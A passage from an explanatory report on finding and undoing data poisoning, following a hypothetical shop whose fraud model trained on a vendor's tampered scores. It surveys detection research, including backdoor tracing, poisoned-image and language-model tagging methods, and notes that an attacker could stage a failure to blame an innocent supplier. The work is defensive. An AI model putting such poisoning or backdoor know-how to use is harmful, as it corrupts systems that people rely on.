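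| Labels | Whether each came from a payment dispute, a reviewer or a model, and which version |
| Selection by the model | Every order, including refused ones, with the model version and refusal threshold |
| Warm starts and distillation | The parent or teacher of each model |
| Choice of settings | The snapshot behind each comparison |

A trace that follows all of these routes may soon mark nearly everything the shop has produced since March. It should therefore record the route that led to each item, so that the shop can deal with a model trained on 100,000 bad rows before one that only shares a scaling constant.

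### When the trail leaves the company

So far the shop has owned every record it needed. Cesarano and Monperrus consider the general case. They call an artefact traceable if someone can list and verify all its ancestors and descendants. They argue that ordinary software is close to traceable because anyone with the source files can recompile the program and compare the result. AI systems are less traceable for several reasons.

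First, a model can have several parents. A distilled model inherits from its teacher and from the dataset used to imitate that teacher, while a merged model, made by combining the parameters of several others, inherits from all of them. Records can easily omit some of these parents. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the most downloaded parent of each merged model to avoid counting the same model several times. This is sensible for statistics, but a forward trace from any other parent would miss the merged model.

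Training is non-deterministic, so repeating it cannot confirm a claim about what a model was derived from. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore want the lineage graph to record how each training run proceeded, including how the hardware was arranged. They would also include policy decisions, such as the test score a model needs for release, because a different threshold can put a different model into use. They seem to overstate how much models differ from ordinary software in having many parents, since most programs also combine many source files, and the inability to check a model's derivation by repeating the training is a more basic difference.

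Finally, the lineage crosses organisations, each of which may have reasons to keep its part secret. A data licence may forbid disclosure, a training method may be a trade secret, and an admission about data may lead to a lawsuit. Model names are also unreliable, because a company may compress a model to make it run faster and keep the original name, though the compressed version gives slightly different answers.

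Outsiders can reconstruct some of a dataset's lineage from public documents. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents read the web pages, papers and code repositories for 83 popular datasets used to refine language models, then do the same for the sources those datasets were built from. This produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. It had inherited them from upstream sources without naming the test. Poisoned rows could spread the same way as these leaked test questions. The method depends on somebody having documented each link.

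When no record shows which model came from which, investigators can sometimes compare the models themselves. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one model, the child, was made by fine-tuning another, the parent, which means training it further on new data. The method subtracts the suspected child's parameters from the parent's and adds the difference to the values from which the parent's own training began. The result is a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. All three models are then run on selected inputs to check whether the child's responses and the third model's together account for the parent's. The test needs the parameters of both models and examines one suspected pair at a time, so it can support a suspicion but can't produce a list of a model's descendants.

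### The LAION-5B case

The discovery of child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B in December 2023 called for a very large forward trace. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found known images by matching fingerprints and used similarity searches and classifiers to find new candidates, which outside organisations then verified. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it at once and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

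Tracing the bad rows went fairly well. LAION (2024) reports that it had computed hashes of the images in early 2023 to stop anyone from slipping false ones into the dataset, so it could compare those hashes with lists from child-protection organisations without opening any images. It removed 2,236 links out of 5.8 billion and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Holders of old copies could delete any links missing from the new version. They would not learn which links were illegal, because LAION had also removed tens of millions of others.

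LAION-5B consists of links and captions, and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes how hard it is to clean such a dataset, or stop its distribution, when no central authority hosts the images. Fortune (2023) reported that many image generators derived from LAION's data in some way, but that it wasn't always clear which ones. The public largely had to rely on what companies chose to disclose. OpenAI said it didn't use LAION. Google had built its Imagen model on a LAION dataset, then decided in 2022 not to release it.

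Even existing lists are unreliable. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, LAION's page for part of the cleaned dataset lists 33 models as trained on it. Some of them were last updated in October 2023, ten months before the cleaned version came out, so they presumably used the old one. The page doesn't separate models trained on the old version from those trained on the cleaned one.

Tracing a model to contaminated data doesn't guarantee that anyone will remove it. A Stanford report had named an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the model stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after that report, until the company Runway removed it and described the removal as a planned retirement of old models.

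A later case shows how much a search can miss if it stops at the dataset. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* concerns NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images used to train software that detects nudity. The centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to show abuse or other harmful material involving minors. It had to search academic papers to find out who had used the collection, and it identified more than 250 that cited or used the images or a classifier trained on them. Of the 50 projects it examined, 13 had used the images and 29 the classifier.

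## Finding poisoned data by testing it and the model

Without B's notice, the 51 deliveries would have looked much like all the others in the shop's records, because a provenance stamp shows where a value came from but not whether it did harm. On the second view, the buyer should therefore find bad data by experiment. The basic experiment is to leave out some data, retrain the model and see whether it improves.

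### Testing one row at a time

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed an early version called Reject on Negative Impact, or RONI. They showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled email, useless. RONI trains one filter on a set of trusted messages and another on the same set plus one suspect message, then compares the two on other messages whose labels are known. If the suspect message lowers accuracy by more than a threshold, RONI keeps it out of training. According to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), the threshold comes from the average harm that single training examples do. Nelson and colleagues found that the defence stopped some attacks.

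RONI is slow because it needs a training run for every row. Even if each run on a small trusted set took only a second, the shop's 1.2 million rows would take about two weeks. A single row also rarely changes accuracy measurably, so RONI may miss poison that does harm only in combination, as *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* points out. It may also miss a targeted attack. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) objects that methods like RONI assume bad data affects test-set performance, and poison may not.

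If the trusted set is small and the rows have many features, the test can overfit, according to *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021). Its result for a row then depends on chance patterns in the few trusted examples. But if the trusted set is large, the buyer can train on it alone and ignore the suspect data, as *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) observes.

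### Testing one source at a time

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, test groups of rows instead. They reason that an attacker usually controls only some sources, such as a few sensors in a network or a few card accounts, so rows from one source tend to be all good or all bad. Removing a whole group makes the harm easier to see, and the number of training runs depends on the number of sources, not rows. The method requires provenance records that the attacker can't forge.

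Their first algorithm is for a buyer with some trusted rows. For each untrusted source, it trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except that source, then scores both on the trusted rows. If the model without the source does better, the algorithm discards that source before testing the next.

The second algorithm needs no trusted rows:

1. Split each source's rows at random, half for training and half for evaluation.
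2. For each source, train one model on all the training rows and another without that source's rows.
3. Score both models on the evaluation rows, leaving out those from the source under test.
4. If the model without the source does better, discard the source from both halves.

Without the exclusion in step 3, a bad source's false labels would count as correct answers. Baracaldo and colleagues show this in a small simulation. They generated 200 clean points, each a number *x* with a label that is usually 1 if *x* is positive and 0 if negative, so the best boundary is at 0. A bad source then added 10 points at *x* = 10 and 20 points at *x* = 1, all labelled 0. These points moved the model's boundary to 2.84, and removing them from training moved it back to −0.20. But when the source's points stayed in the evaluation set, this repair appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the repaired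 model labelled the points at *x* = 1 as 1, which counted as errors against their false labels. When the points were also removed from the evaluation set, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, which exposed the source.

That simulation is the paper's only test of the second algorithm. Baracaldo and colleagues tested the first more fully, on simulated networks of devices in which each device sent either only clean rows or only poisoned ones. The table gives some of their results for an attack on a two-class problem, where guessing would score 50%. "RONI" is a later, calibrated version of the method.

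| Rows per device | Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Testing by source | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 50 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 76.9% |

In the first row, the attack made the undefended model no better than guessing. Testing by source recovered 25 of the 40 percentage points lost, and RONI recovered almost none. But in the second row, testing by source did worse than no defence, probably because it discarded honest devices. The algorithm drops a source if removing it raises accuracy by any amount, so a chance difference is enough. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that such mistakes can be very harmful and that the size of the groups must be chosen carefully.

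A safer rule would require a larger improvement than chance could explain. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for poisoned data, helps control for chance by comparing the effect of removing the suspect examples with that of removing the same amount of other data, and by repeating each training run with three random seeds.

Baracaldo and colleagues write that neither defence helps when half the devices or more are compromised, but they are referring to an experiment with 100 rows per device. Their table, which seems to disagree, covers 10, 50 and 70 rows per device. In it, testing by source still helps in all three cases when 50% or 60% of devices are compromised, and in two of the three at 70%. Some of these figures look unreliable, since with 50 rows per device the defended model scores higher when half the devices are compromised than when a fifth are. An honest majority evidently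 helps, but the results don't show a sharp limit at 50%.

The trusted set also had to be fairly large. With 1,000 training rows, the method needed at least 120 trusted rows to improve on no defence and about 280 to come close to perfect detection. In a second test, on handwritten digits, the smallest trusted set had 90 rows and the training set only 120. A buyer in that position might well do better to train on the trusted rows.

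The shop would have to adapt the method, because B supplies one column of the table, not whole rows. It could treat each of B's daily batches as a source and blank the scores instead of deleting the orders. A year of batches would need about 366 training runs, or two and a half days at ten minutes each. But blanking one bad day's 2,000 scores would leave the other 98,000 false scores in place, and the improvement might be too small to notice. Grouping the batches by month would make the effect of March's scores easier to detect, although April's group would mix 40,000 false scores with 20,000 true ones.

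### Working back from a wrong prediction

Targeted attacks and backdoors hardly change overall accuracy, so a backward trace starts from a prediction that someone knows to be wrong. Two figures describe how well such a trace works. The identified fraction, α, is the share of the bad data that the buyer has found, and precision is the share of flagged rows that are bad.

*Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning* (Cao, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes KARMA, a system that traces a spam filter's errors to its training emails. Users report misclassified emails, and an administrator checks the reports. KARMA groups the confirmed errors by shared features and finds the training email most similar to each group. It grows a cluster of similar emails around that one and measures how well the filter would classify the checked emails without having learned from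 the cluster. If accuracy rises, KARMA enlarges the cluster until the improvement stops. It then removes the harmful clusters and repeats the search.

Cao and colleagues ran 95 attacks on the SpamBayes filter, using 465,661 training emails from Enron's archive. Some attackers mislabelled emails, while others injected spam full of ordinary words. The poison made up between 0.5% and 30% of the training set. KARMA found a median of 99.2% of the poisoned emails, and removing what it flagged brought accuracy back to within one percentage point of the unpoisoned filter's. The search typically took about six times as long as training.

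KARMA also flagged a median of 9.2% of the clean emails. If these medians held for an attack on 1% of the training set, KARMA would flag about 4,600 poisoned emails and 42,000 clean ones. An administrator would have to inspect a tenth of the training set, whereas Cao and colleagues assumed only 1% when they estimated the manual work. Skipping the inspection did little harm to accuracy in their tests, but an administrator trying to find out who sent the poison would have to search through mostly clean emails.

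The checked emails were too few and too unusual to replace the training set, and filters trained on them alone scored below 60%. Trusted data can therefore be useful for finding poison even when it isn't good enough to train on, which partly answers the objection to RONI. Detection was less complete with fewer reports. In one attack, cutting the reported errors to a tenth reduced the fraction of poison identified from 98.2% to 83.2%, though three rounds of repairs and fresh reports restored it.

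Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, trace poison in neural networks from a single wrong prediction. They first estimate how each training example affects the model's parameters and use the estimates to divide the examples into two clusters. Next, they train the model further so that it approximately forgets one cluster, and check what happens to the wrong prediction. Let *F* be the original model, *F*⁻ the model after forgetting, *x* the input and *y* the wrong answer. The loss ℓ is low when a model is confident in *y*. The cluster counts as innocent if

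ℓ(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*) ≤ ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*),

because the model is then at least as confident in the wrong answer without it. Shan and colleagues set innocent clusters aside and divide the rest again, until they can remove no more. For one backdoor in an image classifier, the loss was 0.09 at the start, 0.02 after the model forgot an innocent cluster and 6.91 after it forgot a poisoned one.

They tested the method on six attacks, using four image datasets and one of malware. In every case, precision was at least 98.4% and the method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned data. The slowest traces took about three and a half hours. The method can also recognise errors not caused by poison, because forgetting either cluster then disturbs the prediction and the trace stops after the first round. In a test with 100 ordinary errors from each dataset, it attributed none to poison. The shop would need this,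 since any fraud model misses some frauds every day.

Influence functions are another way to connect a prediction to training rows. They estimate, without retraining, how a prediction would change if one row counted slightly more. Up to a choice of sign, the score for a row is

*g*(prediction)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(row).

Each *g* is a gradient, a list of how fast the loss on that case changes as each parameter changes. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. A row scores highly if adjusting the model to fit that row better would also make it more confident in the prediction. (Some repair methods use the same estimate to update the model's parameters.)

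These scores work poorly by themselves on large neural networks. When Shan and colleagues used them to trace a simple backdoor, precision and the identified fraction were both below 69%. They attribute the poor accuracy partly to poisoned examples working as a group, so that each one contributes little. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

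*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gets better results by measuring how the scores change. It takes one image that the poisoned model misclassifies, gives it a random label, and blurs, rotates or recolours it. The scores of poisoned training images then drop sharply, because the altered image no longer matches what the model learned from the poison. The scores of clean images mostly change little or in no consistent direction. The method repeats this with many alterations and flags the training images whose scores drop nearly every time.

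Li and colleagues tested three attacks on each of two collections of 50,000 small images, poisoning at most 1% of the training images. After retraining without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases. The best rival methods did so in three. Removing a fifth of the poisoned images was enough for one attack, but another required removing nearly all of them. Precision was only 2.1% to 37.3%, so most of the flagged images were clean. Shan and colleagues reported much higher precision, but the tests aren't directly comparable because their standard backdoor attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, and false alarms lower precision more when poison is rare. In a test on larger images, starting from five misclassified images instead of one raised precision from 49.0% to 66.7%.

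### Training a language model to name its sources

Backward traces take a lot of work for large language models, which are trained on many datasets in several stages. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) build tracing into the training. They give every dataset a tag and train the model on two versions of each example: the ordinary question and answer, and a copy with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The trained model answers normally, and adds a dataset's tag only when a developer puts the marker before the question.

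Mo and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, which covered subjects from medical advice to invented authors. On new questions, the models named the right dataset about 96% of the time. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, trained to guess the dataset from the finished answer, was right about 98% of the time. DebugLM's main advantage over such outside methods is on answers that contain few clues. When answers were limited to a single letter, its accuracy remained high while the outside methods failed. DebugLM also beat the classifier on questions that combined facts from two sources, by more than 99% to about 95%. That test was lenient, however, because the model had ten attempts and succeeded if both correct tags appeared at any point, even among wrong ones.

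A correct tag shows that a question resembles a dataset, but not that the dataset caused the answer. The five datasets differ so much in subject that the model may learn to recognise the subject. A vendor's tampered March delivery would probably resemble its sound February delivery far more closely than these datasets resemble each other. The method also did well with finer divisions, such as 199 authors within one dataset, but those divisions differed in content too.

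With DebugLM, a developer can make the model refuse questions related to a bad dataset by putting the dataset's tag after the marker. The model then declines nearly all of those questions and almost none about the other datasets. This works immediately, without retraining, which is useful in an emergency. But the parameters don't change, so the bad data still influences the model, which also withholds useful answers on the same subject. The method has to be in place before training starts. Mo and colleagues add that someone could train a model to give false tags, and that nobody knows whether the approach would work with millions of sources.

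### Starting from a few confirmed examples

An investigation often ends with a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poison. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) use such examples to find the rest. Their method targets clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters images slightly but leaves their labels correct. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the altered images.

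SAGE needs only 22 verified images from a training set of 50,000. Twenty are clean, two from each of the ten classes, and two are poisoned. A neural network trained on a different collection turns every image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. SAGE uses these lists to compare each unverified image with the 22, then averages their clean or poisoned labels, giving more weight to more similar images. If the average is closer to poisoned than to clean, SAGE removes the image.

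Against three attacks that each aimed to make the model misclassify a single image, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images at every strength tested. It removed between 1.5% and 2% of the training set, and between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. SAGE did less well against one backdoor, which still worked 46% of the time after cleaning, down from 94%. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images.

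The method depends on the verified images being right, and Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one of the "clean" examples is poisoned. They also tested it only on images. It might work on the shop's orders, with a few scores that B has confirmed as false in place of the poisoned images. But if the intruder chose ordinary-looking scores, the bad orders might be no more similar to one another than to good ones.

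### Where tests still need records

Before B's notice, the shop would have had trouble meeting the conditions for most of these methods. Payment disputes give it fairly reliable labels, but those labels don't show whether a device-risk score was right. To get trusted scores, the shop would have needed B to recompute some or a rival vendor to assess the same devices. A backward trace also needs a visible failure, which a backdoor doesn't cause until someone uses it.

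The bad data also generally has to be a minority. Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker controls at most half the training data. B's false scores make up nearly 14% of the scores in the June training set, well within that limit. If the shop trained only on orders from March and April, the false scores would make up 100,000 of the 120,000 scores, and a test for unusual scores might flag the true ones.

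Even a successful test can only identify suspect rows. A rollback also requires knowing which other datasets, models and decisions the same delivery reached. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could also stage a failure that leads the trace to an innocent supplier, so they want reliable provenance records and a human check before anyone assigns blame. Baracaldo and colleagues' method and DebugLM both require the source of each row. Testing can replace records only for a buyer who wants a better model and doesn't need to know what else the delivery affected.

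Tests are most useful in combination with records, which can make up for low precision. Suppose a backward trace flags 1,000 of the shop's scored orders and only 13% of them are bad, about the precision of Δ-Influence in one of its tests. Deleting the 1,000 would leave 99,870 false scores in the training set. But if the shop has batch numbers, it can count the flagged orders by B's delivery date. If the 870 false alarms are spread evenly over the year, about 120 of them fall in the 51 days from 1 March to 20 April. All 130 bad orders also fall in those days, so the shop would see about 250 flagged orders there, roughly twice the rate in the rest of the year. That is enough reason to suspect B's feed and ask B about those dates. If B confirms them, the shop can use the batch numbers to find the other 99,870 rows.

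## Rolling back by restoring an earlier model or retraining

The shop can use the batch numbers to list the 100,000 bad rows, but its models still contain what they learned from those rows. On the third view, the shop can trust only a model that was never trained on them.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, and each step depends on all the earlier ones. A bad row therefore influences every later step, and for complex models there is no efficient way to calculate and subtract that influence. The owner has to return to parameters saved before the row arrived or start again. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) agree in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that retraining gives the best result if the owner has found all the bad data. Retraining without that data also removes harm that nobody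 has noticed. If B's intruder planted a backdoor, the shop doesn't need to know the trigger, because the new model never learns from the rows that contained it.

Bourtoule and colleagues were concerned with people's right to have their data erased, and they say their standard is far stricter than poisoning requires. A shop could accept harmless traces of B's false scores, but it would have to show that the traces are harmless, which is hard for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

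### The steps in order of speed

Before changing anything, the shop should copy the evidence. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes the model's parameters among the things to copy. The shop should also suspend any clean-up job that deletes old table versions. It can then proceed in this order:

1. Cut off B's feed and use a fallback (minutes).
2. Put the last clean model back into use (minutes to hours).
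3. Rebuild the training set from a snapshot, without the false scores (hours to days).
4. Retrain (about ten minutes for the shop, but weeks for the largest models).
5. Test the new model (hours to days).
6. Release it gradually (days to weeks).

The shop has reason to cut off the feed on 10 June even though the tampering ended on 20 April, because it has only B's word that the intruder is gone. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends containment measures that are reversible and that stop ongoing harm first, and cutting off a feed is easy to reverse.

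When B's feed is cut off, a better fallback than the shop's usual models is a second model that the shop trained in advance without B's device-risk score. The usual models can handle a blank score, since 40% of orders never have one. But suppose 1% of scored orders are fraudulent and 3% of unscored ones, because devices unknown to B are riskier. If every order arrives without a score, the usual models treat ordinary customers like owners of unknown devices and refuse too many of them. The payment-risk system in *PersonaAgent* (2026) has a similar fallback. It adds information from stored profiles to the score of a basic fraud detector, and if any step of the profile lookup fails, it returns the basic detector's score.

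Restoring the earlier model comes before retraining because a new model takes time to prepare. Dasari (2026) notes in *When to Retrain* that the existing model normally stays in service until its replacement is ready. Without the restoration, the contaminated June model would stay in service during retraining.

AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends testing each new model and earlier versions on the same data and looking for specific areas where the new one is worse. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends trying to reproduce the attack. If B found that the intruder had used the value 0.1737, the shop could write that value into old fraudulent orders and check that the new model still catches them.

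The model's performance is harder to judge in the first days after release, because payment disputes arrive weeks later. Until then, the shop can watch the distribution of the model's scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that this gives a signal within minutes or hours but misses fraud that leaves the distribution unchanged. A full comparison takes much longer. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) describes a trial at the payment company Ant International that randomly divided about 28 million transactions among three models and ran from 8 June to 14 October 2026. After an incident, the shop can't wait four months, so it might send 5% of orders to the new model for a few days and then increase the share.

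### Four replacements for the June model

The 1 March model is available immediately and is clean if B's dates are right, but it was not trained on the 300,000 orders placed in March, April and May. How much that matters depends on how quickly fraud changes. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018), which used data from two of Microsoft's business partners, found that a model with fixed features performed much worse than expected from offline tests because the patterns of fraud had changed. Dasari's evidence is mixed. In simulations with models that learned nothing between retrainings, accuracy after the data shifted differed by 15 to 55 percentage points depending on the retraining policy. But in a public dataset of 590,000 transactions, Dasari found no consistent loss of accuracy, even though 190 of the 428 features had shifted by the midpoint.

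The shop can measure the loss itself by comparing the 1 March and 1 May models on May's orders, because B's scores were genuine again that month and neither model had trained on those orders. It should leave out orders that the May model refused, because their labels are that model's own decisions. If the 1 March model does nearly as well, the shop does not need to rush the repair.

The second option is to delete the 100,000 bad rows from the 1 June snapshot and retrain on the other 1.1 million. This is simple and removes every false score, but it also discards 39 sound features and an outcome for each deleted order. It leaves only unscored orders, 66,700 of them, from 1 March to 20 April. If a new kind of fraud appeared that spring among customers whose devices B knew, the model would have no examples of it from those weeks.

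Blanking only B's score keeps all 1.2 million rows, but it changes what a blank means. Before the repair, the 480,000 blank scores belonged to devices unknown to B, and 3% of those orders were fraudulent. The repair adds 100,000 orders from known devices, of which 1% were fraudulent. The fraud rate among blanks becomes

(14,400 + 1,000) / 580,000 ≈ 2.7%.

The model then underestimates the risk of live orders without a score. With different data, it could overestimate that risk instead. If a wave of fraud in those seven weeks had pushed the rate among the known devices to 6%, the rate among blanks would be about 3.5%, and the model would treat a temporary rise in fraud as an effect of missing scores.

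A separate marker for withdrawn scores largely solves this. The model can then learn about the 100,000 rows separately, without changing what it learns from ordinary blanks. No live order will have the marker, so whatever the model learns about it does little harm. The shop could instead drop the score for every order, which avoids the bias but loses 620,000 genuine scores.

Corrected scores from B would restore everything, but B might compute them using information it learned later. Suppose B learned in May that a phone belonged to a fraudster. If B uses that knowledge to recompute the phone's score for 3 April, the training set will contain information that wasn't available on that date, and the model will give B's score too much weight. The shop needs to ask for the scores B would have given on each date, and can check B's method by having it recompute February's scores too. If these differ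 much from the scores the shop stored, B has probably used later information or a newer formula. Correction may also be impossible if the intruder damaged B's own records.

| Replacement | Ready | Rows used | Genuine scores used | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March model | At once | 1.2 million | 720,000 | Everything learned since February |
| Delete the rows | Within a day or so | 1.1 million | 620,000 | Sound features and outcomes of 100,000 orders |
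| Blank the scores | Within a day or so | 1.2 million | 620,000 | The usual meaning of a blank, unless marked |
| Use corrected scores | When B delivers | 1.2 million | 720,000, if B is right | Independence from B's account |

None of the three retraining options fully deals with the fraud labels that the shop's own models gave to refused orders. At a refusal rate of 2%, 5,200 of these labels from March to May came from false scores or contaminated models. Deleting the bad rows removes 2,000 of them, and the other two options remove none. The shop should have someone review those orders or leave them out of the training data.

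Combining the options is sensible. The shop can restore the 1 March model on 10 June, replace it within days with a model trained with marked blanks, and use B's corrected scores only after checking them. Because a training run takes ten minutes, the shop can also try both deletion and blanking. It would train each version on orders up to the end of April, test it on May's orders, and then retrain the better version on the whole period.

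### What has to go back together

Restoring the 1 March model file isn't enough, because the model works properly only with the other components in use at the time.

| Component | What can go wrong if only the model goes back |
|---|---|
| Feature code | The code now measures distance in kilometres, but the model learned from miles |
| Encoder, which turns categories into numbers | Code 17 meant one make of phone in March and means another in June |
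| Stored averages | The average device-risk score for each make still includes B's false scores |
| Refusal threshold | The June threshold refuses too many or too few orders |
| Vendor's format | A has renamed a field since March, so the old code finds no value |

These faults can all occur without an error message. Cesarano and Monperrus call such links undeclared couplings and propose an equivalent of the lockfile, which in ordinary software lists the exact version of every component. Some systems already do part of this. *PersonaAgent* releases its components as a package and restores the previous package if scores shift unexpectedly. *zScore-N* (2026) describes a system for rating cryptocurrency wallets. Each run of the system produces a manifest that records the source file, schema version and input snapshot behind each output.

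The shop has to treat the stored averages differently from the rest and recompute them from clean data, because March's values are out of date and false scores contributed to June's.

Thresholds need to be checked after every retraining, even when nothing else has changed. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, observes that a retrained model tends to give different scores, which disrupts any system that acts on them. Berlin converts each model's raw scores to a fixed scale based on the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate cases that a threshold would flag. A converted score of 0.5 always corresponds to a rate of 0.1%, and 0.3 to 1%. On a public set of card transactions, the actual rates were within 2.3% of their targets for target rates between 0.1% and 10%. The test used one model and one split of the data, so it doesn't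 show how well the scale holds from one release to the next.

The method needs only legitimate cases. To estimate a false-positive rate *p* to within a relative error *r*, it takes roughly

*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*²*p*)

of them. If the shop wants to refuse 1% of honest orders, give or take a tenth of that, it needs about 40,000 honest orders that the model hasn't trained on. It receives more than that every month.

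A buyer that queries a vendor's model can restore its own software but not an earlier version of the vendor's model. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users could not select the earlier version. Similarly, if B replaced its scoring formula in May, the shop's 1 March model would receive scores calculated differently from those in its training data.

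### Why the new parameters differ, and where training starts

If the shop retrained twice on the same clean snapshot, it would probably get two models with slightly different parameters. Neural network training starts from random values and processes the data in random order. Parallel processors also add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences accumulate over millions of steps. Some simple models are an exception because their training problem has only one solution.

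The models may still behave almost identically. In *zScore-N*, networks that started from different random values agreed to within a sixth of a point. But even a small difference can reverse a decision on an order close to the threshold. To count the decisions that B's false scores changed, the shop should first train several clean models and measure how often they disagree with one another. Disagreement with the contaminated model is evidence of harm from the false scores only if it exceeds that level.

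Proving that the poisoned data was removed requires records of the data snapshot, the code and the starting parameters used for training, because a change in the model's parameters doesn't prove it.

A warm start from the June model would defeat the purpose of retraining. The new rows would all be genuine, but the false scores helped to set the starting parameters. *FedShard* (2025), which presents a method for removing one participant's data from a jointly trained model, states that both the training data and the initial model must be free of the removed data's influence. Further training on good data may weaken a backdoor, but it isn't exact removal, whereas a warm start from the 1 March model would be.

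Models that learn continuously are the most at risk of having no clean version to restore. In Dasari's tests, a simple model that updated itself after every case did so well that none of the retraining policies improved it by a practically significant amount. A company with such a model might reasonably stop retraining and keep only the latest version. A single bad row would then contaminate its only copy, so it needs to save the parameters regularly.

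### Keeping old snapshots

The shop can retrain only if it has kept the data. The values in one monthly training set take 384 MB, so two years of snapshots take about 9 GB. Storing them costs about 20 cents a month at the Amazon price that Bourtoule and colleagues quoted, $0.023 per gigabyte per month. A company with a billion rows and a thousand features would need 8 TB for each snapshot and would pay about $4,400 a month for 24 of them. It could cut this to about $540 by storing each month's rows only once, since consecutive 12-month training sets share 11 months.

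Keeping data for two years may not be enough, because some of Equifax's duplicated debts went back at least 34 months before the company found them. Models are usually much smaller than the data, so the shop can keep every one, along with its encoders and thresholds.

Privacy law sets a stricter limit than cost. Bourtoule and colleagues cite laws in the European Union, California and Canada that give people a right to have their data erased. If a customer uses this right, the shop may have to remove that customer's orders from every snapshot, even though snapshots are supposed to be unchangeable. Restoring the 1 March model could also bring back a model trained on orders from people who have since asked for erasure. The shop therefore needs to keep a list of erasure requests, with as little personal information as possible, and check it before restoring anything. It also needs to record each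 permitted change to a snapshot, so that it can tell whether a content hash no longer matches because of tampering or because of an erasure request.

Licences can also leave blanks in a rebuilt training set. Dukler, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, consider training data from sources whose terms of use differ and may change. If B's licence required the shop to delete scores after a year, or when the contract ended, a rebuilt training set would have no scores from B for the older orders. The shop would have the same problem with blanks as before, but over a longer period. A buyer should compare the retention period in each licence with the length of its training window.

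### What retraining costs

For models like the shop's, retraining is routine. Dasari describes a fixed schedule as the industry standard, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) says that card-fraud models commonly get nightly updates. Ant International's 2026 trial included a decision-tree model that the company refits repeatedly. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) says that how often to retrain depends on the cost of each run, the cost of mistakes and the model's future performance. A rollback adds one run to this schedule, and most of the effort goes into repairing and checking the data.

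Small neural networks are also quick to retrain. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) retrained image classifiers from scratch in an average of 485 seconds on one dataset and 701 seconds on another. Methods that adjust the existing model took about a minute or less. These timings are rough because several jobs shared a processor. Still, an owner who can retrain in about 12 minutes has little reason to use a method that only approximates retraining.

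*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for large language models with billions or trillions of parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. On processors that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this would take about 500,000 processor-hours and cost about $1 million at $2 an hour, and the largest models need far more.

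However, the computation required depends on when the bad data entered training. If a company fine-tuned the same model on 100 million tokens from a vendor, it could return to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning without the bad rows. By the same calculation, this would take less than four processor-hours. The survey's conclusion is therefore too broad for companies that buy data only for fine-tuning, provided that they kept the original model and it was clean.

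### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues try to make retraining cheaper by limiting how far each row's influence can spread. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

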